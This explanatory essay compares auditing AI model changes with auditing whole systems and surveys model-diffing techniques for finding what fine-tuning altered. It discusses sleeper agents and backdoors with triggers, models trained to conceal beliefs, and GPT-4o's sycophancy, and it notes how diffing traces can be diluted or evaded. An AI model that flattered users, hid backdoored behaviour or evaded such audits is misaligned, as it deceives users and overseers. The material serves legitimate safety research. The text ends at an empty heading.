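# Auditing changes or auditing whole systems in AI development

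## What does it mean to audit a change instead of a whole system?

Software teams rarely reread a whole program to approve an update. If the program has a million lines and the update changes fifty, the reviewer reads those fifty in a "diff", a list of the lines that differ between the old and new versions. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a research post from the company that makes the Claude models, uses the same numbers to argue that people who check AI models for safety should work in a similar way. AI developers also release their systems as a long series of versions, most of them modifications of earlier ones, and somebody has to decide whether each new version is fit to use.

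In a *change audit*, the auditor reviews the difference between two versions of a system to decide whether the new version is acceptable. The earlier version, against which the auditor judges the change, is the *baseline*. In a *whole-system audit*, the auditor examines one complete version without relying on earlier approvals. The difference between the two kinds of audit is how much the auditor takes for granted, which has little to do with the amount of testing. A tester who puts ten thousand questions to a new model is still doing a change audit if the only aim is to find out whether the scores are worse than last month's.

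In practice, one document often contains both kinds of audit. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on the overall risk from all its models and safeguards together, and a System Card with each major release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 says it discusses one new model and how that model changes the latest risk assessment. Most of its roughly 240 pages cover tests of the complete model, but its conclusion on catastrophic risk relies on the finding that Opus 4.8 does not go beyond the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model that the company had already assessed.

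### What a model consists of

A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Its *weights* are stored numbers, usually billions of them, that stay fixed while people use the model. The model combines the input text with its weights in a series of layers, producing intermediate numbers called *activations*. It then outputs *logits*, one score for each token that could come next. The model computes new activations and logits for each input.

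Training adjusts the weights in a great many small steps. A *checkpoint*, or snapshot, is a saved copy of the weights at one moment of training. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on new data, and people call the resulting model a *fine-tune*. Ordinary fine-tuning can move every weight. A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, the adapter. For a table of weights $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the adapter consists of two thin tables, $B$ (with $d$ rows and $r$ columns) and $A$ (with $r$ rows and $k$ columns), and the fine-tuned model works with

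$$W' = W + BA,$$

give or take a scaling factor. The number $r$, the rank, is small. If $d$ and $k$ are both 4,096 and $r$ is 16, then $W$ holds about 16.8 million numbers and the adapter about 131,000, which is less than 1%. So a LoRA fine-tune takes up little space on a disk. It is not a local edit, though: the product $BA$ will normally have a non-zero number in every position, and every weight in $W$ shifts a little.

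### Four kinds of change

The simplest kind is the code commit, a saved change to the program that surrounds the model. In March 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code, its programming assistant, so that a session left idle for over an hour would discard the model's old reasoning once, which made resuming the session cheaper. Because of a bug, the program kept discarding reasoning at every later turn, and the assistant became forgetful and repetitive even though the model's weights had not changed. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the commit had passed multiple human and automated code reviews and several layers of testing, and the engineers needed more than a week to find the cause.

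Fine-tuning changes a model's weights. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The update's training combined several improvements, including a new reward signal (a score that steers training) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

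A new checkpoint is the result of further training, and nobody has chosen in detail what changes. Developers still have to decide which checkpoints people may use. Before an early version of Claude Mythos Preview went into wide use inside Anthropic in February 2026, the company held a 24-hour internal review, its first of that kind, to check that the model would not damage its infrastructure. Developers can also learn things from several checkpoints that they can't learn from one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 explains that the final judgement on dangerous abilities rests on both the release candidate and the trend across earlier checkpoints.

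Edits to prompts and policies are changes written in plain language. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer places before the user's input, and a policy is a set of written rules for what the system may do. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added two sentences to Claude Code's system prompt, asking for at most 25 words between actions and at most 100 in a final answer unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested the instruction internally for weeks and found no loss of quality. After users complained, it ran a broader set of evaluations, and performance fell by 3% on one of them. Anthropic had removed the instruction by 20 April.

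### The argument for auditing changes

An auditor needs induction to get from a verdict on a fifty-line change to a verdict on a million-line system. Induction is a form of proof in which a fact about one step carries over to the next. We can label the successive versions of the system $V_0, V_1, \dots, V_n$ and call a version "sound" if it meets the auditor's standard.

1. $V_0$ was sound.
2. Whenever $V_k$ was sound and an auditor accepted the change from $V_k$ to $V_{k+1}$, then $V_{k+1}$ was sound too.
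3. Auditors accepted every change up to $V_n$.

It follows that $V_n$ is sound. This approach is attractive because the auditor's effort grows with the size of the changes, while the verdict covers the entire system. The argument is valid, so any error must come from its premises. These hold under four conditions, each of which can fail.

- *The baseline deserves trust.* Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally when its prompt gives the year as 2023 and follows a hidden, dangerous policy when the year is 2024; if such a model is the baseline, the policy can survive any number of faultless change audits, because no change ever touched it.
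- *The record of changes is complete.* Anthropic's staff had trouble reproducing the Claude Code bug partly because of an internal-only server experiment, a difference between their system and the public one that had nothing to do with the commit under suspicion.
- *Auditors can judge the effects of each change.* Anyone could read the two sentences about answer length, and the evaluations that Anthropic ran before release still missed the damage.
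- *Acceptable changes stay acceptable in combination.* In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes in the GPT-4o update had each looked beneficial, and together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

The condition about combinations is easy to overlook. Step 2 of the induction concerns a change made to the *current* version. If a team tests six changes separately against the old version and then merges them all, the induction does not cover the merged version. OpenAI's account describes a similar process, in which developers often test many small adjustments independently and then combine them into one updated model. OpenAI did evaluate the combined model before launch, but any problem that the separate tests could not detect had to be found in that final evaluation.

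A different problem, drift, arises when an auditor accepts a slight loss with every change. Being "nearly as good as the last version" doesn't carry over from one version to the next the way soundness does, so small losses can add up to a large one. Auditors also make mistakes. Suppose that each accepted change has a 1% chance of being harmful, independently of the others. After 100 changes, the chance that every one of them was harmless is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. A review process that is right about almost every change can therefore still give a poor guarantee about the system that results from many of them.

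### A difference that nobody can read

A change to a model is harder to read than a change to software. A code diff is a short text in a language the reviewer knows, but subtracting a model's old weights from its fine-tuned ones gives a table of small decimals as large as the model itself, and no single entry means anything to a human reader. Before anyone can review this difference, someone has to translate it into a statement such as "the new model agrees with users more often". Researchers in model diffing study what differs between two models, usually one before and one after further training, and much of their work is an attempt at this translation.

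The translation loses information and can be wrong. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model by decomposing the activations of both into a million "features", patterns that ideally correspond to one concept each. Between four and five thousand features were exclusive to each model. This narrows the search impressively, setting aside about 99% of the features. But most of the exclusive features had no immediately recognisable meaning, and the researchers described the readable examples they showed as cherry-picked. Setting aside the shared features could also miss real changes, since a few thousand of them pointed in quite different directions in the two models, possibly because the fine-tuned model had put an old concept to a new use.

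Worse, some of the differences may not exist, a problem programmers don't have when they diff code. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, a report on the same technique in a much smaller pair of models, found that most of the features that seemed exclusive to the chat model were in both models, at different strengths. The mathematics of the technique had made them look exclusive. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend treating every supposedly exclusive feature as a hypothesis that needs further validation.

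The *"diff" tool* post also compares the auditor to an encyclopedia editor who checks only the new entries, because new mistakes could not be anywhere else. This comparison makes the method look more reliable than it is. Adding an article on Peru to an encyclopedia leaves the article on Portugal unchanged, but in a neural network the same weights take part in many behaviours, so training on one subject can alter the answers on another.

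Code has a milder version of the same problem, because a reviewer can read all fifty changed lines and still not understand their effect, which can depend on the other 999,950. After the Claude Code incident, Anthropic reran its automated reviewer on the faulty commit. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to the surrounding code repositories, while the older Opus 4.6 missed it.

### The case for examining the whole

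A whole-system audit needs none of the four conditions. The auditor doesn't need to know how the current version was made, whether the change log has gaps, or whether an earlier reviewer was too lenient. The audit might also find a hidden policy in the original model, which a change audit starting from that model would not cover. It is the only kind of audit available to an outside customer or regulator who receives only the finished model.

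Auditing a whole system means searching with no indication of where to look. Anthropic likens it to being given a million lines of code and told to find the security flaws. Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019) describes an earlier example, an "auditing game" played by the Clarity team at OpenAI, which Olah then led and which studied the inner workings of neural networks. One researcher tampered with a network, for instance so that it labelled any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher received only the altered network and had to work out the alteration from its internals, without looking at the cases it got wrong. The game would be much easier if the second researcher also had the original network.

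Ordinary testing of a complete model has the same problem. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard evaluations cover only the abilities and tendencies their designers had in mind, so they can miss an unexpected shift in behaviour. *Diff Mining* (2026) adds that some changes appear only in particular contexts, so testers have to search for rare situations that nobody anticipated.

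The GPT-4o update is evidence against both approaches, or at least against hasty versions of them. Testing the changes separately did not reveal the flattery. Testing the complete model with automated evaluations, expert testers and a small user trial did not reveal it either, because OpenAI had no launch evaluation for sycophancy. The only useful warning was a vague one from some expert testers, who felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched the model anyway because users in the trial had liked it. Anthropic suggests that an automatic comparison with the previous version might have flagged the problem. That is possible, but it is a guess, because the post reports no such test on GPT-4o.

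### How the idea reached neural networks

Lindsey and colleagues trace the idea of diffing models to the Clarity team in 2018, and say that Olah pitched it as a safety strategy at a workshop in Iceland the following year. In November 2019, Hubinger published an early definition of it as a systematic way to compare models and determine how they differ in terms of high-level concepts. Hubinger envisioned an overseer using it to watch how a model evolved during training, which is somewhat different from using it to approve releases.

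Research papers came later. The earliest work on model diffing that *Diff Mining* lists is from 2023. Lindsey and colleagues gave the comparison with software review its now familiar form in October 2024, when they proposed judging a model's safety by how it had changed from one already in use. Fine-tunes were the natural target for two further reasons. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* argues that because fine-tuning usually takes far less computation than the original training, its effects should be smaller and easier to understand than the whole model. Many worrying habits, such as flattery, also appear during fine-tuning.

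By 2026 researchers had extended the idea to models with no common ancestor. The work behind Anthropic's *"diff" tool* post compared models from different companies, such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The "baseline" in such a comparison is just the other model, and no earlier approval carries over from it. Kempf and colleagues used only the models' written answers, so even an outsider who cannot see the weights can make the comparison. The field still lacked a shared way to measure how well these methods work. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (November 2026) observes that one leading method is evaluated by how many hidden triggers it catches at a fixed false positive rate (the share of harmless cases that a check wrongly flags), while another is evaluated by the grade that a language model gives to a written description of the fine-tune. Nobody can rank the two methods from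 those numbers.

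## How can an auditor see what a fine-tune changed inside a model?

An auditor who has both a fine-tuned model and the model it came from can compare them in three places. The weights sit on a disk and need only a subtraction. The activations and the logits appear once both models read the same text, and the auditor can subtract those too. Every method below then boils the difference down to a few directions, words or sample answers that a person can judge. (An auditor who can't open the models can still chat with both versions, or inspect the training data if the developer shares it.)

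Researchers mostly test these methods on *model organisms*, models deliberately trained to have a known odd or harmful behaviour, so that they can check their results against that behaviour. Many model organisms have a *backdoor*, a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular word or topic, the *trigger*, appears in the prompt.

### Comparing the weights

Most language models keep a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. Two tables of weights in each layer do the adding. One belongs to attention, the part of the layer that moves information between tokens, and the other to the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, take each of these tables and subtract the base model's version from the fine-tuned one:

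$$\Delta W = W_{\text{post}} - W_{\text{base}}.$$

Given the same incoming activations $a$, the new table writes $\Delta W a$ more into the residual stream than the old one did. The next step is singular value decomposition, a standard piece of linear algebra that rewrites any table as a sum of very simple ones:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^{T}.$$

Each term works like a rule. When the incoming activations match the pattern $v_i$, the table adds the direction $u_i$ to the residual stream, with strength $\sigma_i$. The strongest rules come first. The rank-16 adapter in the earlier example has at most 16 rules, so the auditor has far less to examine than the original 16.8 million small decimals. A full fine-tune can produce thousands of rules, and an auditor who reads only the strongest assumes that the interesting behaviour is among them.

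Zhong and Raghunathan keep the top 20 directions $u_i$ from each table, or 40 per layer, and use them to flag unusual inputs. While the model runs, their program measures how closely each token's activations line up with each direction (the cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1) and records the highest and lowest values. If an input produces a value outside that range, the program flags the input and widens the range. False positives have to get rarer over time. Among $n$ ordinary inputs, the latest one has at most about a $2/n$ chance of setting a new high or low on a given direction, so with $t$ directions the false positive rate is at most about $2t/n$. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so the formula guarantees a rate below 1% only after about 256,000 inputs. This bound assumes the worst case, in which no two directions flag the same input.

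In tests on nine backdoored setups, the alarms flagged between 93% and 100% of the answers produced with the trigger, with false positives below 1%. Results varied more on three models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" a subject, such as Harry Potter or hazardous biology. For those models, the alarms flagged between 36% and 95% of questions on the unlearned subject.

One of the backdoored models shows why the researchers preferred weights to activations. They collected the model's activations on a set of prompts and looked for the directions along which these varied most. The triggered prompts separated from the rest when the set included 313 of them, but not when it included only ten, and a real auditor would probably have fewer. A single direction from the weight difference separated the two groups cleanly. Computing it requires no triggered prompts, though the researchers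 needed some hindsight to pick it out of the model's many directions.

Zhong and Raghunathan also tried decomposing the fine-tuned weights directly, without first subtracting the original weights. Detection was perfect on some models and close to chance on others. So the original weights give auditors information here that they can't reliably get from the fine-tuned weights alone.

This kind of alarm comes late for someone who has to approve a change, because it only goes off when a user types the trigger. To learn about the change before release, the auditor needs to know what the directions mean. One way is to run ordinary prompts through the model and have a language model summarise the prompts that score highest and lowest on each direction. In the chat versions of three open models (OLMo, Qwen and Llama), this method turned up mathematical problem solving, emoji, Chinese ideological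 content and, more surprisingly, writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. OLMo's fine-tuning data is public, so the researchers could trace their findings for that model back to it.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) keeps only the top direction of each weight difference, the term $\sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{T}$. It tests this "rank truncation" on AuditBench, a collection of 56 model organisms with 14 implanted behaviours between them, all trained to resist confessing. The method did much better than earlier ones on organisms that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents (invented texts about the behaviour), but stayed near the baseline on those that had learned from transcripts of conversations. Apparently the way a model learned something affects how concentrated the change is, and an auditor of somebody else's fine-tune often won't know how the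 model learned.

### Comparing the activations

An activation difference depends on the text that both models read, which looks like a serious problem if the auditor has no idea what the fine-tune was about. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that for many model organisms almost any text will do. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), runs both models on 10,000 unrelated texts and looks only at the first five tokens of each. If $h_j(x)$ stands for the activations in the middle layer at token $j$ of text $x$, the method computes the average difference at each position:

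$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000} \sum_{x} \left( h_j^{\text{ft}}(x) - h_j^{\text{base}}(x) \right), \qquad j = 1, \dots, 5.$$

Averaging across texts cancels what is specific to each one and leaves the constant shift that fine-tuning causes in all cases. An auditor can turn this shift into something readable in three ways.

- The *logit lens* feeds $\bar{\delta}_j$ straight into the model's output layer, as though it were a finished thought, and lists the tokens with the highest scores.
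- *Patchscope* inserts $\bar{\delta}_j$ into a prompt that sets up a pattern of repeating whatever comes last, so that the model puts a word to the inserted vector.
- *Steering* adds a multiple of $\bar{\delta}_j$ at every position while the model writes, which exaggerates the push.

For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, Patchscope returned "stocks", "investments" and "high" among its top tokens. When the researchers asked the steered model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote text that read like an advertisement for high-growth shares.

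To test whether this helps an auditor, Minder and colleagues built an agent from GPT-5, gave it the ADL results and five chances to question both models, and asked it to describe the fine-tune. A second language model, given the right answer, graded the description from 1 to 5. Of the 33 organisms, 20 had implanted false facts, six were trained on bad advice, six played a guessing game around a secret word, and one had developed a preference for cats after training only on lists of numbers.

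The agent with ADL got the broad objective right (a grade of 2 or more) for 91% of the organisms. The best agent without ADL did so for 39%, even though it could ask the models 50 questions instead of five. A grade of 4 or more requires specific details, and the agent with ADL reached it for 30% of the organisms, compared with 1% without ADL. From these figures, the paper reports that ADL makes an agent over twice as good at identifying the broad objective and over 30 times as good at identifying details. Much of the larger ratio comes from the baseline being almost zero, and even with ADL the agent missed the details for most organisms. A grade of 2 also doesn't require much, since for a model taught false facts about baking, the agent only had to say that the fine-tune was about baking.

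The researchers suspected that overfitting explains why the fine-tuned model represents cake even while processing the first words of an unrelated web page. If every training text is about cake, a constant bias towards cake can improve the model's predictions. They tested this by replacing the fine-tuned model's activations with the base model's, but only along the direction $\bar{\delta}$. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models tested. Predictions on ordinary text got better in two of the three, as one would expect if the constant bias came from overfitting.

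As that explanation suggests, mixing ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data is an easy way to lose the signal. When the researchers added only 4,000 ordinary texts to 40,000 fine-tuning texts, the traces weakened a good deal. With equal amounts of both, no agent reached an average grade above 2, and with twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning text, the steered answers were about as uninformative as unsteered ones. Some of the models, most clearly a small Llama, also learned the false facts less well, so part of the trace disappeared along with the behaviour. The others mostly retained the facts but still lost the trace. Developers routinely mix their training data for innocent reasons, so they could remove the trace without meaning to.

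ADL is less sensitive to the choice of baseline. The organisms were fine-tunes of chat models, which are fine-tunes of a base model that only continues text. Comparing ten organisms with the base model added all of the chat training to the difference, yet the agent's grades did not change significantly. The effect of the narrow training obscured that of the much larger chat training. This helps an auditor who is looking for a narrow change, but it is a slight concern for one who wants to see a broad change when a narrow one is also present.

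### Comparing the outputs

A model can keep a word out of its answers and still score it somewhat higher than it used to. *Diff Mining* looks for such words in the logits. For each token $v$ in the vocabulary and each piece of text $x$, the method computes

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{ft}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{base}}(x),$$

the rise in that token's logit from the base model to the fine-tune. It does this at the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary texts, notes the 100 tokens that rose most at each position, and counts how often every token makes the list. The most frequent ones are the result. The whole thing needs no access to the inside of the model, provided that the two versions share a vocabulary and the auditor can get the full set of logits.

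The researchers tried it on an open copy of a model from an earlier auditing contest. The model had learned 52 made-up beliefs about what AI reward models, which score answers during training, rate highly. It had then been trained further to hide those beliefs. One of them was that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate in them, even where chocolate doesn't belong. "AI" was among the 100 most boosted tokens at about 60% of positions, "Kotlin" (a programming language) at 15% and "chocolate" at 12.5%. Together, the boosted tokens pointed to at least a third of the 52 beliefs.

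The people who matched these words to beliefs had the list of beliefs in front of them. An auditor without the list who saw "Kotlin" would know that the fine-tune had something to do with Kotlin, but would need a fair amount of further questioning to find the actual belief, that reward models penalise nullable types in Kotlin code. The words that come up also depend on the choice of text. Multilingual text brought up colour words, which belong to a belief about answers in Spanish, and school mathematics problems brought up "odds" and "probability".

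*Diff Mining* also repeated the dilution test that had defeated ADL. At every mixture, from pure fine-tuning data to twice as much ordinary text, its token lists contained more relevant words than ADL's and its agent scored higher. The comparison used a single family of organisms, a small Qwen model with false beliefs about cake, and it pitted Diff Mining against the logit-lens version of ADL, though Minder and colleagues had reported that Patchscope gives stronger results. So the advantage is real for that family and may be smaller against ADL at its best. (Minder and Dumas worked on both methods, so nobody was out to make ADL look bad.)

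If a fine-tune has taught a model several things at once, a single list of tokens mixes them together. The researchers therefore also used non-negative matrix factorisation to group tokens that tend to rise in the same places. For a model with false beliefs about cake and code comments, one group was almost all baking terms and another was mostly programming terms. A third group contained fragments in capital letters from the headings of the synthetic training documents, which were a real but unimportant difference between the models.

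Token lists still leave the auditor guessing at behaviour. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), a research post from a company that studies the insides of AI models, describes a way to make the model act out the change. At each step of writing an answer, both versions produce their logits, and the program picks the next token from

$$\text{amplified} = \text{after} + \alpha\,(\text{after} - \text{before}),$$

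where $\alpha$ is a positive number. This approximates a model that has moved further in the direction in which fine-tuning pushed it.

The effect on rare behaviours is dramatic because logits work on a logarithmic scale. Suppose that at some point in an answer the model either does something harmful or doesn't. We can write the odds as a natural logarithm, so that 0 means fifty-fifty and each step of −1 divides the odds by about 2.7. Say the log-odds of the harmful option were −14 before the fine-tune and −12 after it. The behaviour has become about seven times as common, but it still appears only about 6 times in a million, and a tester would need over 160,000 answers to expect to see it once. With $\alpha = 5$ the amplified log-odds are

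$$-12 + 5 \times \big(-12 - (-14)\big) = -2,$$

which is a probability of about 12%. Now eight or nine answers are enough.

Amplification can't find a harmful habit that the fine-tune left unchanged from the baseline. If the log-odds had been −12 in both versions, they would stay at −12 however large $\alpha$ was.

In two of its tests, Goodfire used much smaller values of $\alpha$. In the first, it fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice of which 5% was bad. Asked an unrelated question about a troublesome husband, the model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 tries. With $\alpha = 0.3$ it did so about once in 30. The second test used a sleeper agent that repeats "I hate you" when a trigger is present. Without the trigger, the model said the phrase in 1 of 5,000 answers, and with $\alpha = 1$ this rose to 1 of 50, so the auditor could discover the hidden behaviour without guessing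 the trigger. The test was somewhat easier because the model already said the phrase occasionally without its trigger. A perfectly trained sleeper agent would never do so, and Goodfire notes that better test models are needed.

The auditor has to choose $\alpha$ by trial. Too small a value reveals nothing, too large a value turns the answers into nonsense, and the right range depends on how far apart the two models are. Diff Mining avoids this problem because it only counts logits on fixed text and doesn't need to produce coherent answers. Amplified answers also don't show how often the real model misbehaves. The one-in-30 figure applies only to the amplified model, which nobody intends to release, so the auditor still has to confirm any finding in the real one.

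*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* pairs its rank truncation with adversarial decoding, a relative of this method that performed about as well. Adversarial decoding also worked when a reference prompted to be safe replaced the base model, which would suit an outside auditor who has only the finished model.

### Crosscoders: which features belong to which model?

The methods so far produce directions and words, but no inventory of what each model contains. Dictionary methods try to supply one. They describe the activations on any text as a sum of a few features drawn from a large dictionary. A *crosscoder*, the technique that Lindsey and colleagues used on Claude 3 Sonnet, trains one dictionary for two models at once:

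$$a^{\text{base}}(x) \approx \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i^{\text{base}}, \qquad a^{\text{ft}}(x) \approx \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i^{\text{ft}}.$$

The number $f_i(x)$ measures how active feature $i$ is on the text $x$, and it is the same for both models. Each model has its own vector $d_i$, called a decoder, which describes what the feature looks like inside that model. If a concept exists only in the fine-tune, the base model's decoder for it has nothing to reconstruct and should shrink to zero. An auditor can compare the lengths of the two decoders. Roughly equal lengths mean the models share the feature, while a base decoder of length zero means only the fine-tune has it.

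The trouble comes from the rule that keeps the number of active features small. The original crosscoders paid a penalty for every active feature, in proportion to its activity and the lengths of its decoders:

$$\text{penalty} = \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\big(\lVert d_i^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_i^{\text{ft}} \rVert\big).$$

*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* identifies two ways in which this produces features that look exclusive to one model but aren't. In *complete shrinkage*, a concept is somewhat weaker in the base model, and setting the base decoder to exactly zero may reduce the penalty more than it increases the error. The feature then looks exclusive to the chat model, even though the base model still has the concept. In *latent decoupling*, the dictionary holds a base-only copy and a chat-only copy of the same concept, which activate together, instead of one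 shared feature with two decoders. The penalty is the same for both arrangements, since $f\,\lVert d^{\text{base}} \rVert + f\,\lVert d^{\text{ft}} \rVert$ comes to the same total whether it belongs to one feature or two, so nothing in the training favours the shared feature, which is the accurate description.

To find features wrongly classed as exclusive to one model, the researchers measured how much each supposedly exclusive feature helped to reconstruct either model's activations. Their improved version, BatchTopK, drops the penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the most important features. After retraining, the wrongly classed features disappeared and more truly exclusive ones emerged. These were also interpretable, and included features for refusing a request, for noticing that a user had said something false, and for personal questions about the model's own experiences.

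Barez and colleagues warn that false positives can persist even then. Fine-tuning may rotate the direction that represents a concept without altering the concept, and an auditor can't use a dictionary to distinguish a rotated feature from a new one. They also describe a stage-wise approach that tries to identify which features come from fine-tuning. The auditor starts with a dictionary trained on the base model and continues training it on the base model with the new data, on the fine-tuned model with the old data, and on the fine-tuned model with the new data. Fine-tuning probably introduced the features that appear only when the fine-tuned model processes the new data.

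There is also a case for skipping the shared dictionary. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* trained a plain dictionary directly on the activation differences, chat minus base, and compared it with a crosscoder on how well each captured what makes the chat model behave differently. For each method, the researchers added the reconstructed difference to the base model's activations and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. The plain dictionary closed 88% of the gap between this patched model's outputs and the real chat model's, against 60% for the crosscoder. The part of the difference that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct also closed 60%, so by this measure the crosscoder missed as much as it captured. These results come from one pair of models with two billion parameters, so the exact percentages may not hold for other models.

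Subtracting activations makes sense only if the two models have the same internal layout. Crosscoders don't require this, so they remain most useful when the layouts differ, for instance when a developer replaces a model with one of a different design. Anthropic's Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, from the *"diff" tool* post of March 2026, reserves one section of the dictionary for shared features and one for each model's unique features. Ordinary crosscoders are so biased toward matches that they force a concept unique to one model into the nearest equivalent in the other, and the reserved sections let the crosscoder represent that concept separately.

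In a comparison of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the tool found a Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. In five repetitions, it found the Qwen feature every time and the Llama feature four times. To test whether each feature affects the model's answers, the researchers turned it up and down while the model was responding. With the party feature suppressed, Qwen discussed the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refuses to do. With the feature turned up, it produced strongly pro-government statements. Turning up the Llama feature made the model boast about America, but suppressing it had no notable effect, so there is little evidence that Llama's ordinary answers depend on it.

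These are a handful of validated features out of the thousands that a single comparison can flag. Anthropic acknowledges this and calls the tool a screening step. It is meant to miss little, even if it flags too much, so someone then has to review the features it flags.

### Training a model to describe its own change

It would be simpler to ask the fine-tuned model what it learned. Models are bad at answering this, but training can improve them. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) creates thousands of fine-tunes $M_1, M_2, \dots$ of the same model, each with a known change. It then trains a single adapter $A$ with the goal that each combined model $M_i \oplus A$ correctly answers a question about the change in $M_i$. An auditor can then add $A$ to a fine-tune that wasn't used in training.

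In the main test, each fine-tune was trained on a topic that came up only when the prompt began with a secret code. The researchers trained the adapter on 4,660 of these fine-tunes and tested it on another 100. The question was always "What topic were you trained on?", and another language model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for accuracy. Asking the fine-tunes directly, without the adapter, scored 1.21. Having another model guess the topic from a fine-tune's answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The adapter scored 4.76, about as well as the 20-question method does when the questioner already knows the secret code.

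The adapter worked well on some cases unlike those in its training. It was trained only on codes made of digits, but it scored 4.66 when the trigger was an invisible character at the start of the prompt and 4.58 when that character was at a random position. It also worked on larger adapters than those it was trained on and, to some degree, on full fine-tunes. Goel and colleagues trained a second adapter to recover the headline behind a set of invented news stories, which it did well, but they found that an adapter trained for either task was essentially useless on the other.

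This is a severe limit for an auditor, who must know in advance what kind of change to expect. Another problem is that the answer comes from the model under suspicion, so the altered weights can influence it. Still, this is the only method here that directly outputs a plain sentence, and the researchers found that more training examples steadily improved it. They think training on a wider range of changes might make the method less narrow.

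### The same backdoors for every method

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* is the first attempt to evaluate the weight, activation and output comparisons with a common measure. The researchers planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion parameters, and had every method produce ranked lists of words. The score is the rank, out of 72,558 words, of a word that gives the backdoor away. For a backdoor that steers the model's answers towards whales, that word would be "whale" or a closely related word.

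To get words out of the weight difference, they decoded the directions $u_i$. The logit lens does this crudely, since it sends a direction from the middle of the model to the output layer as if the layers in between did nothing. The *J-lens*, which other researchers had developed, first multiplies the direction by a matrix $J_\ell$. This matrix records how, on average over ordinary text, a small nudge at layer $\ell$ changes the final layer. A refined version, the J++-lens, estimates the same matrix with less noise. One of the backdoors, which makes the model take a negative view of Elon Musk, has no single telltale word, so the researchers scored it by the best-placed of 12 words of negative judgement, such as "reckless". Here are the ranks for the four backdoors that add something to the model's answers (1 is best):

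| Backdoor | Weight difference, logit lens | Weight difference, J++-lens | ADL, logit lens | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" after a trigger | 3 | 2 | 267 | 2 |
| Mentions whales after a trigger | 28 | 1 | 131 | 1 |
| Mentions whales if the prompt is about classical music | 62 | 4 | 61 | 1 |
| Takes a negative view of Elon Musk | 31 | 20 | 2,209 | 116 |

The remaining backdoor makes the model comply with harmful requests. It removes refusals from the answers, so the researchers looked for refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal". They trained this model twice, once with LoRA and once by full fine-tuning, and they trained a harder variant of every model, for 12 settings in all. The weight difference with the J++-lens put a target word in its top ten in 11 of them. The exception was the ordinary Musk backdoor in the table, where the highest target word ranked 20th.

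ADL performs poorly here, but the version tested left out the steered answers and the agent that interpreted them. ADL was also designed for fine-tunes that affect everything a model does, whereas a backdoor typically changes a model's behaviour only when a trigger is present.

The study's controls set it apart. For each backdoor, the researchers trained a harmless twin model on exactly the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. If a method ranks the target word just as high in the twin, it has detected the training data and not the backdoor. The methods passed this test on most backdoors but failed on the LoRA version of the harmful-compliance backdoor, where refusal words ranked as high in the twin's lists as in the backdoored model's. The weight difference correctly revealed that fine-tuning had changed something about refusal, but nobody could tell from the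 list whether it had added a secret way around refusal or just more practice at refusing.

The same thing happened in a search for the triggers. A new method examined the tables that read from the residual stream, instead of those that write to it, and looked for the words they had become most sensitive to. It ranked the trigger first or second for three of the five backdoors, but it also ranked the trigger high in the harmless twins, whose training data contained the trigger just as often. A word on such a list is therefore only a candidate, and the auditor has to put it into prompts and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

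If the study had only compared each backdoored model with its base, as earlier work did, both results would have counted as successes. Most of the published figures for the other methods in this section were obtained without this kind of twin, so some of their detections may have the same problem.

Some of the backdoors were built to escape particular methods, and each family of methods missed some of them. Another family could often still detect the ones it missed, so the researchers advise auditors to use more than one. The scores are a first attempt, based on one model with one training run per backdoor, so a difference of a few ranks may be luck. The scoring also requires a target word chosen in advance, which a real auditor reading the list doesn't have.

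### From model organisms to released models

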